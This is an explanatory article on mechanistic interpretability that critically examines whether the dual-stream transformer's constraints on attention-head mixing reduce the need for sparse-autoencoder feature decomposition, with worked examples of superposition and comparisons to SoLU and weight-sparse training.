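# Can architectural constraints reduce the need for feature decomposition, and how can attention head specialisation be tested?

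## Attention heads, superposition and the claim being tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its weights and the numbers that pass through them. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers are hard to explain this way because their components rarely correspond to the concepts people want to know about. A component often responds to several unrelated concepts, and the network often uses many components to represent a single concept.

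Most researchers deal with this by training an ordinary network and then fitting a second model that splits the network's internal numbers into more readable pieces. Others change the network itself before training, hoping that its own parts will be readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls the usual approach post hoc and the alternative interpretability by design. If interpretability by design works, it should leave less for the second model to do. Whether it does is an open question, and attention heads are a good place to test it.

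### What an attention head computes

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. The running sum is the residual stream, and after $L$ layers it equals the original token vector $h_0$ plus everything the blocks have added:

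$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell\right)$$

Because this is a sum, a researcher can ask what any one component contributed to it.

The attention block is itself a sum, over several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head has four learned matrices: query, key, value and output. In the arrangement that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, the head's update at position $i$ is

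$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, written as a row, and $d_h$ is the width of the head, usually far smaller than the width of the stream. The query matrix turns the current position's vector into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at every position so far into a key. The dot product of query and key scores how well they match, and softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The value matrix maps each position's vector to $d_h$ numbers, the head takes their weighted average, and the output matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream.

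In a toy example, the three tokens "Anna said she" are represented in a residual stream with two dimensions, one for "this is a name" and one for "this is a pronoun". "Anna" is then (1, 0), "said" is (0, 0) and "she" is (0, 1). The head has a width of one. Its query matrix doubles the pronoun coordinate and ignores the other, and its key and value matrices both pick out the name coordinate. At "she" the query is 2. The keys are 1, 0 and 0, so the scores are 2, 0 and 0, and the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The values are also 1, 0 and 0, so the weighted average is 0.79. If the output matrix puts that number in the name coordinate, the vector at "she" goes from (0, 1) to (0.79, 1) and now includes information from "Anna".

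Ferrando and colleagues' layout of the attention head shows that it does two separable things. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. A plot of attention weights, the most common picture of a head, shows only which positions it reads from.

Head specialisation is the degree to which heads do different jobs and each head does its job consistently. Researchers measure it from attention patterns, from scores on a task, or by ablation, which means removing or replacing a head's output to see what changes. These methods measure different things and can give conflicting results.

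### Three features in two dimensions

The toy head was easy to read because each property had its own dimension. Such properties are called features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the vectors it computes on the way to an answer). The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and tentatively settles on properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature should change the associated behaviour.

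A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than $d$ features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red, green and blue are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with coordinates $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A colour is stored as the sum of these arrows, each scaled by the amount of red, green or blue in the colour. Taking the dot product of the stored point with each arrow reads the colour back.

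Storing pure red gives readings of 1, −½ and −½. The two wrong readings are interference caused by the overlap. Since they are negative, a ReLU, the simple function that sets negative numbers to zero, removes them and leaves exactly red. Storing red and green together gives readings of ½, ½ and −1, and the ReLU leaves the right two colours at half their proper strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 treatment of the theory, describes the same trade-off in general terms: the nonlinear step suppresses small interference but also shrinks the true values. If all three colours are stored at full strength, the arrows cancel, so white ends up at the same point as black.

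So three features fit into two dimensions as long as no more than two are present at once. This condition is called sparsity, and it also applies in larger spaces. For $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a readout of this kind can identify the active features, with high probability, when the expected number active is up to the order of $d/\log n$ and the directions are suitably spread out. If the guarantee must hold for every possible combination of active features, their bound for the best-spread directions falls to the order of $\sqrt d$.

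Trained networks, at least small ones, find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

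Superposition also explains why single components are hard to interpret. In the colour picture, the horizontal coordinate goes up for red and down for green and blue, so it has no single meaning. A neuron or head that takes part in several unrelated jobs like this is polysemantic. However, finding a polysemantic component does not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

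### Fitting a second model afterwards

If a network's activations are sums of a few arrows drawn from a large set, the natural move is to look for the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes out in its basic form as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

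The encoder turns an activation $x$ (here a column) into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and the decoder uses $z$ to produce $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the activation. The function $\sigma$ is usually a ReLU. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one entry in the learned dictionary, a candidate feature direction, and each number in $z$ measures how strongly the corresponding entry is present. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of $z$, which pushes most of its numbers to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. On the colour page, a successful SAE would have three dictionary entries, one along each arrow.

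The penalty depends on the size of the entries in $z$ because a count of active entries has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. But the SAE could make the penalty almost zero without making $z$ any sparser, by shrinking every number in $z$ and enlarging every decoder column to compensate. Barez and colleagues note that practitioners usually prevent this by fixing each decoder column's length at 1.

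An SAE is post hoc because it is trained after the base model. In the usual setup described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), it learns from saved activations of a frozen base model, with a dictionary that may be 32 times as wide as the activation. The loss above is used to adjust the SAE's encoder and decoder. It does not include the base model's query, key, value and output matrices, which stay fixed. **An SAE fitted to a frozen model therefore cannot make that model's heads more or less specialised**; it can only change how researchers describe them. Barez and colleagues also cover hybrid methods, in which researchers fine-tune the language model together with its SAE. These can change the heads, but they do so by training the model on a new objective, so the decomposition is no longer post hoc.

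### The claim and its three parts

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, March 2026) describes a transformer with an architectural constraint, a restriction fixed before training on which parts of the network can exchange information. In this case, the constraint limits the exchange of information between attention heads. Kerce and Fox write that the architecture "does not directly address superposition or feature decomposition", but that its constraints "may reduce the need for" post-hoc analysis with sparse autoencoders because they encourage cleaner separation during training.

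That is a careful sentence, and it is easy to read too much into it. It runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

- **Specialisation.** The constraint makes heads more specialised than they would otherwise be.
- **Readability.** Specialised heads are as readable as the entries of an SAE's dictionary.
- **Savings.** Researchers therefore need less decomposition.

Kerce and Fox's evidence for specialisation is mainly a comparison of how well individual heads find what a pronoun refers to. They say their analysis covers language-modelling loss and limited probing of heads. Claims about readability and savings are extrapolations from those results.

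The extrapolation can fail even for a perfectly specialised head. A head could attend to the right antecedent at every pronoun and do nothing else, which would make it perfectly specialised whether measured by attention patterns or by task score. But suppose its width is two, and it copies whether the antecedent is a person, a place or a company, stored as three arrows 120 degrees apart. This is the colour problem again, because neither of the two coordinates represents "person". Reading the output would require finding the three arrows, which is what an SAE is for, so specialisation would neither make the output readable nor save the work of decomposing it.

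A real head has far more room for this. In one of Kerce and Fox's configurations, each head is 64 dimensions wide. Keeping heads separate limits what passes between them, but not how many directions share the space inside each one. It could conceivably make the crowding worse, if a head that can no longer rely on other heads has to fit more into its own 64 dimensions. This is speculation, but it would be worth measuring before deciding to do without an SAE.

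Barez and colleagues describe a precedent, the softmax linear unit, which made neurons compete so that a few would dominate. More neurons became interpretable, but the remaining features stayed packed together in weakly active neurons, and a later normalisation step amplified them again.

SAE features are also an unreliable standard for readability, so a head could be as readable as an SAE feature and still not be very readable. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) often share fewer than half their features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had some parts frozen at random values. When a simple classifier used the five most useful features to detect a concept, the trained SAEs beat the best frozen versions by only 3.0% to 7.9%.

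The need for feature decomposition depends on what someone is trying to do, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to any architectural constraint. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons in ordinary models steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do, without a dictionary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes Anthropic's interpretability team moving away from its long-term effort to decompose models fully, mainly because of more immediate safety work. Neither development is evidence about separated heads. To show that a constraint reduces the need for decomposition, one has to ask the same question about the constrained model and a dense baseline (a model trained in the same way but without the constraint), and show that answering it takes less decomposition in the constrained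 model.

Even if every attention head were fully readable, the feed-forward blocks would still need explaining. Barez and colleagues summarise evidence that much of the transformation of features and the retrieval of facts takes place there. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that attention patterns can reveal which tokens matter, but that it takes further analysis to explain why the model selects them and what the feed-forward blocks then do with them.

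### Where else specialisation could come from

Specialisation is the first claim to test, but heads also specialise for reasons other than architectural constraints. Post-hoc decomposition cannot change the heads, which leaves three alternative explanations for their specialisation.

The most obvious alternative explanation for a specialised head is ordinary training. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that interpretable patterns emerge in standard transformers without any constraint, so a specialised head in a constrained model is, by itself, weak evidence that the constraint caused it. The evidence is stronger if the constrained model differs from the dense baseline by more than two runs of the same model differ from each other.

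An added training loss, such as a penalty for diffuse attention, can also sharpen heads in a network with a standard architecture. Kerce and Fox's released implementation includes an optional loss that scores every layer on its prediction of the next token. Their main experiments left it off, which was sensible because a run with both the loss and the constraint could not show which one caused the result.

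The last rival explanation is the analyst's choice of what counts as a unit and which examples to test it on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points to a head in a four-layer transformer that serves different functions in different contexts. If an analyst tests such a head only on pronoun sentences, it will look like a pronoun head. Heads with several functions may be the norm, since *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, do at least two tasks. The head may even be the wrong unit, as *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) argues, because one task can be spread across several heads. When the analyst uses SAEs, a different dictionary, or a different way of attributing its entries to heads, can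 make the same frozen head look like a specialist or a generalist.

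## How the dual-stream transformer keeps heads apart

In an ordinary transformer, any attention head can copy what any earlier head wrote, because all heads share one residual stream. Kerce and Fox's dual-stream transformer restricts this in two ways. It splits the residual stream into two and lets heads copy from only one, and it cuts each vector into one slice per head and limits how the slices mix. A model can have either restriction without the other, so each needs its own test.

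### Two streams

The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token embeddings, and only attention blocks add to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only feed-forward blocks add to it. Both have the full width of the model, and their sum $x = x_t + x_e$ does the work of the usual residual stream. In layer $\ell$:

$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}\big(\text{CLN}(x^{(\ell)}),\ \text{CLN}(x_t^{(\ell)})\big)$$

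$$x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x_e^{(\ell)} + \text{FFN}\big(\text{CLN}(x_t^{(\ell+1)} + x_e^{(\ell)})\big)$$

CLN is a normalisation step that treats each head's slice separately. The attention block takes two inputs because it uses them for different things:

$$Q = \text{CLN}(x)\,W_Q, \quad K = \text{CLN}(x)\,W_K, \quad V = M_V(\text{CLN}(x_t)), \quad \text{Attn} = M_O\!\left(\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\tfrac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big)V\right)$$

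Queries and keys come from both streams, while values come only from the token stream. The restrictions on mixing apply to the value and output maps, $M_V$ and $M_O$.

The output of a feed-forward block can affect where a head attends, but no head can copy that output to another position. Suppose that in "Anna said she" a feed-forward block at "Anna" retrieves the fact that Anna is a doctor. That fact can lead a later head at "she" to attend to "Anna", but unlike a head in an ordinary transformer, this head cannot copy the fact to "she". A feed-forward block at "she" would have to retrieve the fact again from the name the head copied.

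Kerce and Fox also describe a frozen variant, in which the token stream never changes and attention writes to the context stream instead:

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(0)}, \qquad x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x_e^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \text{FFN}^{(\ell)}$$

The vectors are "frozen" during one pass through the network, but training still adjusts the embedding table they come from. Every head copies only from the original tokens. If one head has copied "Anna" to "she", a later head cannot copy the name from "she" and has to go back to "Anna" itself. This makes attention weights easier to interpret than usual, since the content at each position is just the word there.

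Adding the two streams' update rules together gives, in either variant, $x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \text{FFN}^{(\ell)}$, which is the rule for an ordinary transformer. The split therefore changes nothing unless some component reads one stream without the other. Here the value map does, and the stream constraint's effect comes entirely from this.

*Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) specifies a model without this separation between heads. In its appendix, values come from the combined stream, just as queries and keys do, and the model uses ordinary dense projections and normalisation. As written, the model computes exactly what a standard transformer with gated heads does, and freezing its token stream only changes the notation. The paper's claim that the frozen stream removes hidden backup pathways therefore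 fails, but its main comparison is unaffected because it concerns an added training loss.

In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently tested values that come from the original token alone. They trained 12-layer models with 135 million parameters and an otherwise standard residual stream. Reusing the first layer's values, which contain no context, in all 12 layers raised validation loss from 0.854 to 0.872 bits per byte, or about 2%. Reusing them only in the last four layers lowered the loss from 0.854 to 0.849. Giving each of those four layers its own value matrix and a learned scale lowered it further, to 0.845. A lookup-table version of the same idea also beat standard attention at 780 million parameters. Kerce and Fox freeze the token stream in every layer, and He and colleagues' results suggest that doing so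 in the early layers causes most of the increase in loss.

### Four ways to mix heads

Kerce and Fox's main experiments use six heads and vectors of 516 numbers, so each head has a slice of 86. Ordinary layer normalisation would tie the slices together, because it rescales every number using a mean and standard deviation taken over all 516. Kerce and Fox normalise each slice by itself:

$$\text{CLN}(x)_h = \gamma_h \odot \frac{x_h - \mu_h}{\sigma_h} + \beta_h$$

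Here $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of slice $h$, and $\gamma_h$ and $\beta_h$ are learned.

The value and output maps can then each be one of four kinds. In the table, $x_h$ is slice $h$ of the input and $y_k$ is slice $k$ of the output.

| Mixing | Rule | Parameters per map |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | $y_k = x_k$ | 0 |
| Independent | $y_k = x_k W_k$, where $W_k$ is an 86 × 86 matrix | 6 × 86² = 44,376 |
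| Kronecker | $y_k = \sum_h w_{kh}\, x_h$, where $w_{kh}$ is a single number | 6² = 36 |
| Dense | $y_k = \sum_h x_h W_{hk}$, where $W_{hk}$ is an 86 × 86 matrix | 516² = 266,256 |

A dense map is a six-by-six grid of blocks, one for each pair of heads. Independent mixing keeps the six blocks on the diagonal and sets the others to zero. Kronecker mixing keeps all 36 blocks but reduces each to a single number times the identity matrix. (The name comes from the Kronecker product, which builds the full grid from the small table of numbers.)

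When both maps are independent and the token stream is not frozen, only head $h$ writes to slice $h$ of the token stream, and only head $h$ in later layers copies from it. The model therefore has, in effect, six narrow token streams side by side. By contrast, Kronecker mixing lets a head copy the entire content of another head, scaled up or down, but not rearrange it.

Kerce and Fox order the four kinds as Identity ⊂ Independent ⊂ Kronecker ⊂ Dense, and write that each can approximate anything the kinds to its left can express. The middle step is wrong, because neither independent nor Kronecker mixing contains the other. Take two heads of width two, holding $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$. Kronecker mixing can swap the heads, giving $(c, d)$ and $(a, b)$, but independent mixing cannot, because nothing crosses between heads. Independent mixing can swap the two numbers inside the first head, giving $(b,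 a)$ and $(c, d)$, but Kronecker mixing cannot, because it has to treat $a$ and $b$ alike. The parameter counts also rule out the middle step, since Kronecker mixing's 36 adjustable numbers cannot reproduce every linear map that independent mixing's 44,376 can. Both kinds contain the identity and lie inside dense mixing, but they share only the maps that multiply each head by its own number.

Only independent mixing keeps the heads' content apart. Kronecker mixing is a different kind of constraint, not a weaker version of the same one, so if loss rose from dense to Kronecker to independent mixing, the rise couldn't be read as a response to increasing separation.

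Kerce and Fox recommend the Kronecker setting. Its advantage is that each map has just 36 weights, so anyone can look up the exchange between heads. They found fairly uniform weights near 1 in the first two layers. Taken literally, this means that every head there receives roughly the same content, the sum of all six slices, which is about as little separation as a Kronecker map allows. The weights become more selective with depth and reach about 3.5 in the last layer, where heads draw strongly on particular partners. Head 0 acts as a hub in both maps. The weights measure how strongly heads are connected, but how much passes between them also depends on the size of the source head's output.

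There is a formal argument for some structure in the output map. According to *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026), once a standard output projection has added the heads together, nobody can uniquely recover one head's contribution from the sum alone. With $n$ positions and $H$ heads of width $d_k$, $n(H-1)d_k$ degrees of freedom remain open, which is 430 per position at Kerce and Fox's sizes. This is hardly a barrier to analysis, because a researcher who has the weights can compute each head's term before the addition. Independent mixing makes that step unnecessary, because each head's contribution stays in its own slice.

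### Where heads still share information

Heads can still affect one another in the strictest setting, which Kerce and Fox describe as "complete isolation of head functions". Queries and keys stay dense in every setting. Each head computes them from all six slices of both streams, so what one head writes can change where any other head attends in the next layer.

This gap complicates claims about specialisation. The constraint restricts what heads copy but not where they attend, yet Kerce and Fox's main evidence of specialisation, the pronoun comparison, comes from attention patterns. The constraint can affect those patterns only indirectly, if heads learn different queries and keys when their values are restricted. That could well happen, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

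Feed-forward blocks can also carry information between slices. In all but the strictest setting they are dense, so they read every slice and write to every slice of the context stream. Heads cannot copy the result, but it feeds into later queries and keys, later feed-forward blocks and the final prediction. In every setting, the final step combines all slices because it normalises the whole vector and multiplies it by a dense matrix to score the next token.

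Separate heads may also carry the same information without exchanging any. Each head has its own slice of the embedding, but training can store the same property, such as whether a word is a name, in all six slices. The six isolated heads could then all do the same job.

### What the separation costs

Kerce and Fox measure how much the constraints worsen prediction using validation loss, the average penalty for the model's next-token predictions on held-out text. With a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens and three passes through the data, the dense baseline reached a loss of 2.42. The loss was 2.48 with Kronecker mixing in attention and dense feed-forward blocks, 2.50 with independent attention, and 2.62 with independent mixing throughout.

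The paper reports these as increases of 2.5%, 3.3% and 7.9%, but a percentage of a loss is hard to interpret. If the losses are in natural-log units, as is usual, the dense model's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing evenly among 11.2 tokens. The corresponding number is 11.9 for Kronecker, 12.2 for independent attention and 13.7 for the fully independent model, the strictest setting, which is 22% above the dense model.

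The baseline also makes the recommended setting look better than it should, because it already has two streams, although Kerce and Fox label it a standard transformer. (The main text lists the four losses under the unfrozen mode and an appendix lists the same four under the frozen mode, but both modes have two streams.) In a separate comparison, with 8,000 tokens and one pass through the data, a single-stream model reached a loss of 2.58, against 2.67 with two streams and 2.66 with the token stream frozen. If the increase from using two streams simply adds to the recommended setting's 2.5% increase over the baseline, the recommended setting is closer to 6% worse than a single-stream transformer.

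Independent mixing also shrinks the model, removing five sixths of the weights from every map it applies to. Kerce and Fox infer from the jump between 2.50 and 2.62 that feed-forward blocks benefit more than attention from communication across heads. But feed-forward blocks usually hold most of a layer's weights, so the jump could come from the model being much smaller. Testing a dense model with narrower feed-forward blocks and the same total size as the independently mixed model would distinguish the two explanations.

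A companion study, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), provides the more useful comparison because it adds restrictions one at a time. It trains four models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. Each model has six layers, six heads and a width of 384.

| Model | Token stream | Attention | Feed-forward | Parameters | Validation loss |
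|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Std-T (standard transformer) | none; single stream | dense | dense | 22.2M | 1.81 |
| D-Cas (dense attention baseline) | frozen | dense | dense | 21.2M | 1.84 |
| LFA (late fusion architecture) | frozen | independent | dense | 18.5M | 1.91 |
| CFM (channel-factored model) | frozen | independent | independent | 13.4M | 2.10 |

On Kerce and Fox's reading, the frozen stream costs 1.6%, independent attention another 3.6% and independent feed-forward blocks a further 10%. The LFA is the model they favour, at about 5% above the standard transformer. "Late fusion" refers to the claim that the two streams stay separate until the last step, where

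$$\text{logits} = \text{LMHead}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x_t + x_e)\big)$$

The name "dual-stream" overstates the separation, because queries, keys and feed-forward blocks read the sum of the two streams in every layer. The difference from a standard transformer is that the heads take their values from a copy of the original tokens that nothing overwrites.

Comparing D-Cas with LFA isolates head separation, because the two models share the frozen stream and differ in their attention mixing. Kerce and Fox write that D-Cas shows no specialisation, but they give no head-level scores for it. Their tables compare LFA with Std-T and CFM. Std-T and LFA differ in the source of the values, the mixing between heads and the number of parameters, so comparing them cannot show which of these changes caused a difference in results.

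It is also unclear what D-Cas and LFA have in common. The main text describes LFA's attention as independent. One part of the appendix describes Kronecker value and output maps for it, and another states that both maps are the identity in all three frozen models. If both maps were the identity, "dense" and "independent" attention could not differ in their value or output weights. LFA has 2.7 million fewer parameters, so the models do differ somewhere, but anyone repeating the comparison would need the code to find out where.

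All four losses rise in the order in which the models shrink, so the size problem remains here too. *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) does match parameter counts, in a two-by-two design that crosses separate streams with the added training loss. It measures how many directions in an intermediate vector noticeably change the word probabilities decoded from that vector. The number was about 8 out of 516 in standard models, and separate streams raised it by up to 22, even without the added loss. This result is relevant to steering a model by editing its vectors, but it does not show whether the heads do different jobs.

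### Removing a stream

Kerce and Fox checked that the two streams do different work by removing one at a time from a trained Kronecker model with a loss of 2.85. Removing the context stream raised the loss by 9.5%, to 3.12, and removing the token stream raised it by 36%, to 3.89. They conclude that the token stream carries the essential information and that the context stream refines it.

One would expect this asymmetry in almost any transformer, because the token stream holds the current word and everything attention has gathered from other positions, and a language model has little to predict from without them. A researcher could run the same test on an ordinary transformer, whose residual stream is also a sum, by dropping either the embedding and all the attention updates or all the feed-forward updates. Kerce and Fox report no such test on a single-stream model, so the result cannot show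 that separating the streams changed anything.

The figure of 3.89 is also a hint that the streams overlap. The context stream starts at zero, so if the token stream were zero from the first layer on, the model would have no information about the text. A loss of 3.89 is equivalent to choosing among about 49 equally likely tokens, which seems too good for a model without access to its input. Presumably Kerce and Fox removed the token stream after the feed-forward blocks had copied much of its information into the context stream.

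They also replaced the token stream with embeddings of random words. They write that this did more damage than setting the stream to zero, and argue from this result that the model depends on learned structure in that stream. But in their table, the loss rose by 28% with random words and by 36% with zeros, so zeroing the stream did more damage.

### Sharpening attention

The last test asks whether heads pick out single tokens or depend on blending several. Kerce and Fox multiply the attention scores by a factor $\alpha$ before the softmax, in models that trained with $\alpha = 1$:

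$$A_\alpha = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

In the toy head from the previous section, the scores 2, 0 and 0 gave weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With $\alpha = 2$, the scores become 4, 0 and 0, and the weights become about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. At $\alpha = 16$, most heads put nearly all their weight on one token. Kerce and Fox reason that a model that depends on blending should collapse at this point, while a model that learned to select tokens should keep working.

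The models kept working with the token stream frozen, though the Kronecker model's loss rose 16%, from 1.84 to 2.14, and the independent-attention model's rose 27%, from 1.87 to 2.38. Kerce and Fox take this as evidence that the architectures learn discrete algorithms.

But the dense baseline also survived sharpening. Its loss rose 20%, from 1.80 to 2.16, which puts it between the two constrained models. **Survival under sharpening is therefore no evidence for the constraint.** If anything, the ranking counts against it, because the model with the most separate heads did worst. Kerce and Fox also didn't set a threshold for collapse in advance. In the units used above, the independent model at $\alpha = 16$ is choosing among 67% more tokens than before, which another researcher might reasonably call a failure.

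Kerce and Fox attribute the Kronecker model's smaller loss to its routing weights, which let some heads compensate for bad selections by others. This cannot be the full explanation, because dense mixing allows the same compensation and more. The advantage is also small, with losses at $\alpha = 16$ of 2.14 for Kronecker and 2.16 for dense. Kerce and Fox also report areas under the loss curve of 97.2 for Kronecker and 99.8 for dense, but those areas would require an average loss above 6, and every loss in the table is below 2.4. Joining the tabulated points with straight lines gives areas of 30.9 for Kronecker and 30.8 for dense, which puts the dense model very slightly ahead.

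Sharpening also hurt a larger, standard model in *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), where it lowered the question-answering performance of the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every proportion of hard distracting passages. The researchers had expected sharpening to help by drawing attention to the right passage. Their explanation is that a network's representations fit how soft its attention was during training. Some of the damage in Kerce and Fox's models may have the same cause. If so, that damage is weak evidence of whether their heads select or blend.

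### Scale and data

These dual-stream models are all tiny by current standards. Kerce and Fox give the size as 29 million parameters in one place and about 23 million in another. They trained everything on one workstation with a single graphics card, using grade-school teaching material, which they acknowledge probably makes readable structure easier to learn than web text would. They also warn that the drawbacks may grow with scale. The 780-million-parameter model from He and colleagues offers some reassurance about using context-free values in late layers at larger scale, but it doesn't have separate heads, so it provides no evidence about them.

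Kerce and Fox report one loss per configuration, with no spread across seeds, so it is hard to know whether a gap like the one between 2.48 and 2.50 would appear again in a second run. The losses also aren't comparable between tables, since the frozen Kronecker model with an 8,000-token vocabulary has a loss of 2.66 in the stream comparison and 1.84 in the sharpening test.

None of this work fits sparse autoencoders to both a constrained model and its dense baseline to see which needs more decomposition. Kerce lists the lack of a direct comparison with sparse autoencoders as a limitation of the supervision study and describes the two approaches as complementary.

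## Other constraints meant to make networks readable

The dual-stream transformer limits which heads can copy from which. Most other attempts at readable networks instead limit a quantity, such as the number of nonzero weights or the number of tokens a head reads from, and training determines which ones remain. How they enforce the limit matters for the question of architecture, because a hard limit holds even when it raises the loss, but a penalty only adds to the loss as the quantity grows, so training can still increase the quantity where that improves predictions enough. Some methods apply a limit during training and then remove it, which leaves a network with an ordinary architecture.

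| Approach | What it limits | How it works | Present in the finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax linear unit | neurons active together | built-in competition, no fixed number | yes |
| Weight-sparse training | nonzero weights in each matrix | hard cap, tightened during training | yes |
| Sparse attention post-training | links between tokens | penalty, with a ceiling on the loss | yes, but with no fixed number |
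| Self-ablation | active attention units and neurons | hard cap plus an extra loss | no |
| Mixture of experts | blocks used per token | hard cap, often with a balancing penalty | yes |

### Readable neurons and hidden features

Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU) in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) as a replacement for the activation function in feed-forward blocks:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \operatorname{softmax}(x)$$

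Each neuron's value is multiplied by its share of the softmax, so a neuron keeps most of its value only if that value is well above the others. If four neurons have values (2, 0, 0, 0), the first has a share of 0.71 and an output of 1.42. If the same total is split between two neurons, as in (1, 1, 0, 0), each has a share of 0.37 and an output of 0.37. This favours representing a feature with one neuron rather than several.

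In blinded trials, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. Performance dropped little, but only because Elhage and colleagues added an extra normalisation step after the unit. They warned that this step might allow features to stay hidden in the network. In the example, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). The original (1, 1, 0, 0) gives the same result, so the next layer receives the spread-out pattern at full strength. The share of readable neurons can therefore rise without reducing how much is left to decompose.

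Ordinary neurons may also be easier to interpret than researchers assumed in 2022. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons in language models form as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. If that holds generally, finding readable neurons in a constrained model is little evidence that the constraint made them readable until someone has also examined the neurons of its dense baseline.

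### Networks made mostly of zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the number of nonzero weights. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The networks start dense, and the limit usually tightens over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The limit is strictly enforced, but it fixes only the number of connections. Any two heads can still exchange information if training leaves nonzero weights that connect them, so the method does not impose the kind of separation that Kerce and Fox do.

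The idea is that a neuron with few connections can't easily serve several functions, and that it is harder to spread one concept over many neurons. To check this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that still does the task to a set standard when they freeze everything else at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss.

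The circuit for closing quotation marks has nine edges, and a person can follow all of it:

1. An early feed-forward block has one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head takes its key from the first neuron and its value from the second.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

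The circuit can be read without fitting a dictionary, because each number in it already stands for something recognisable. Those meanings are guaranteed only on the task itself, and only some of the circuit's parts keep the same meaning across all the training data.

Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two. Its first head has queries near zero and constant keys, so it attends equally to everything before it. In a plot of attention weights, it would appear to have no particular function. But its value detects open brackets, so the head computes their average over the text, and a later head compares that average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would dilute the average and make the model fail. Long lists also made dense models of similar ability fail.

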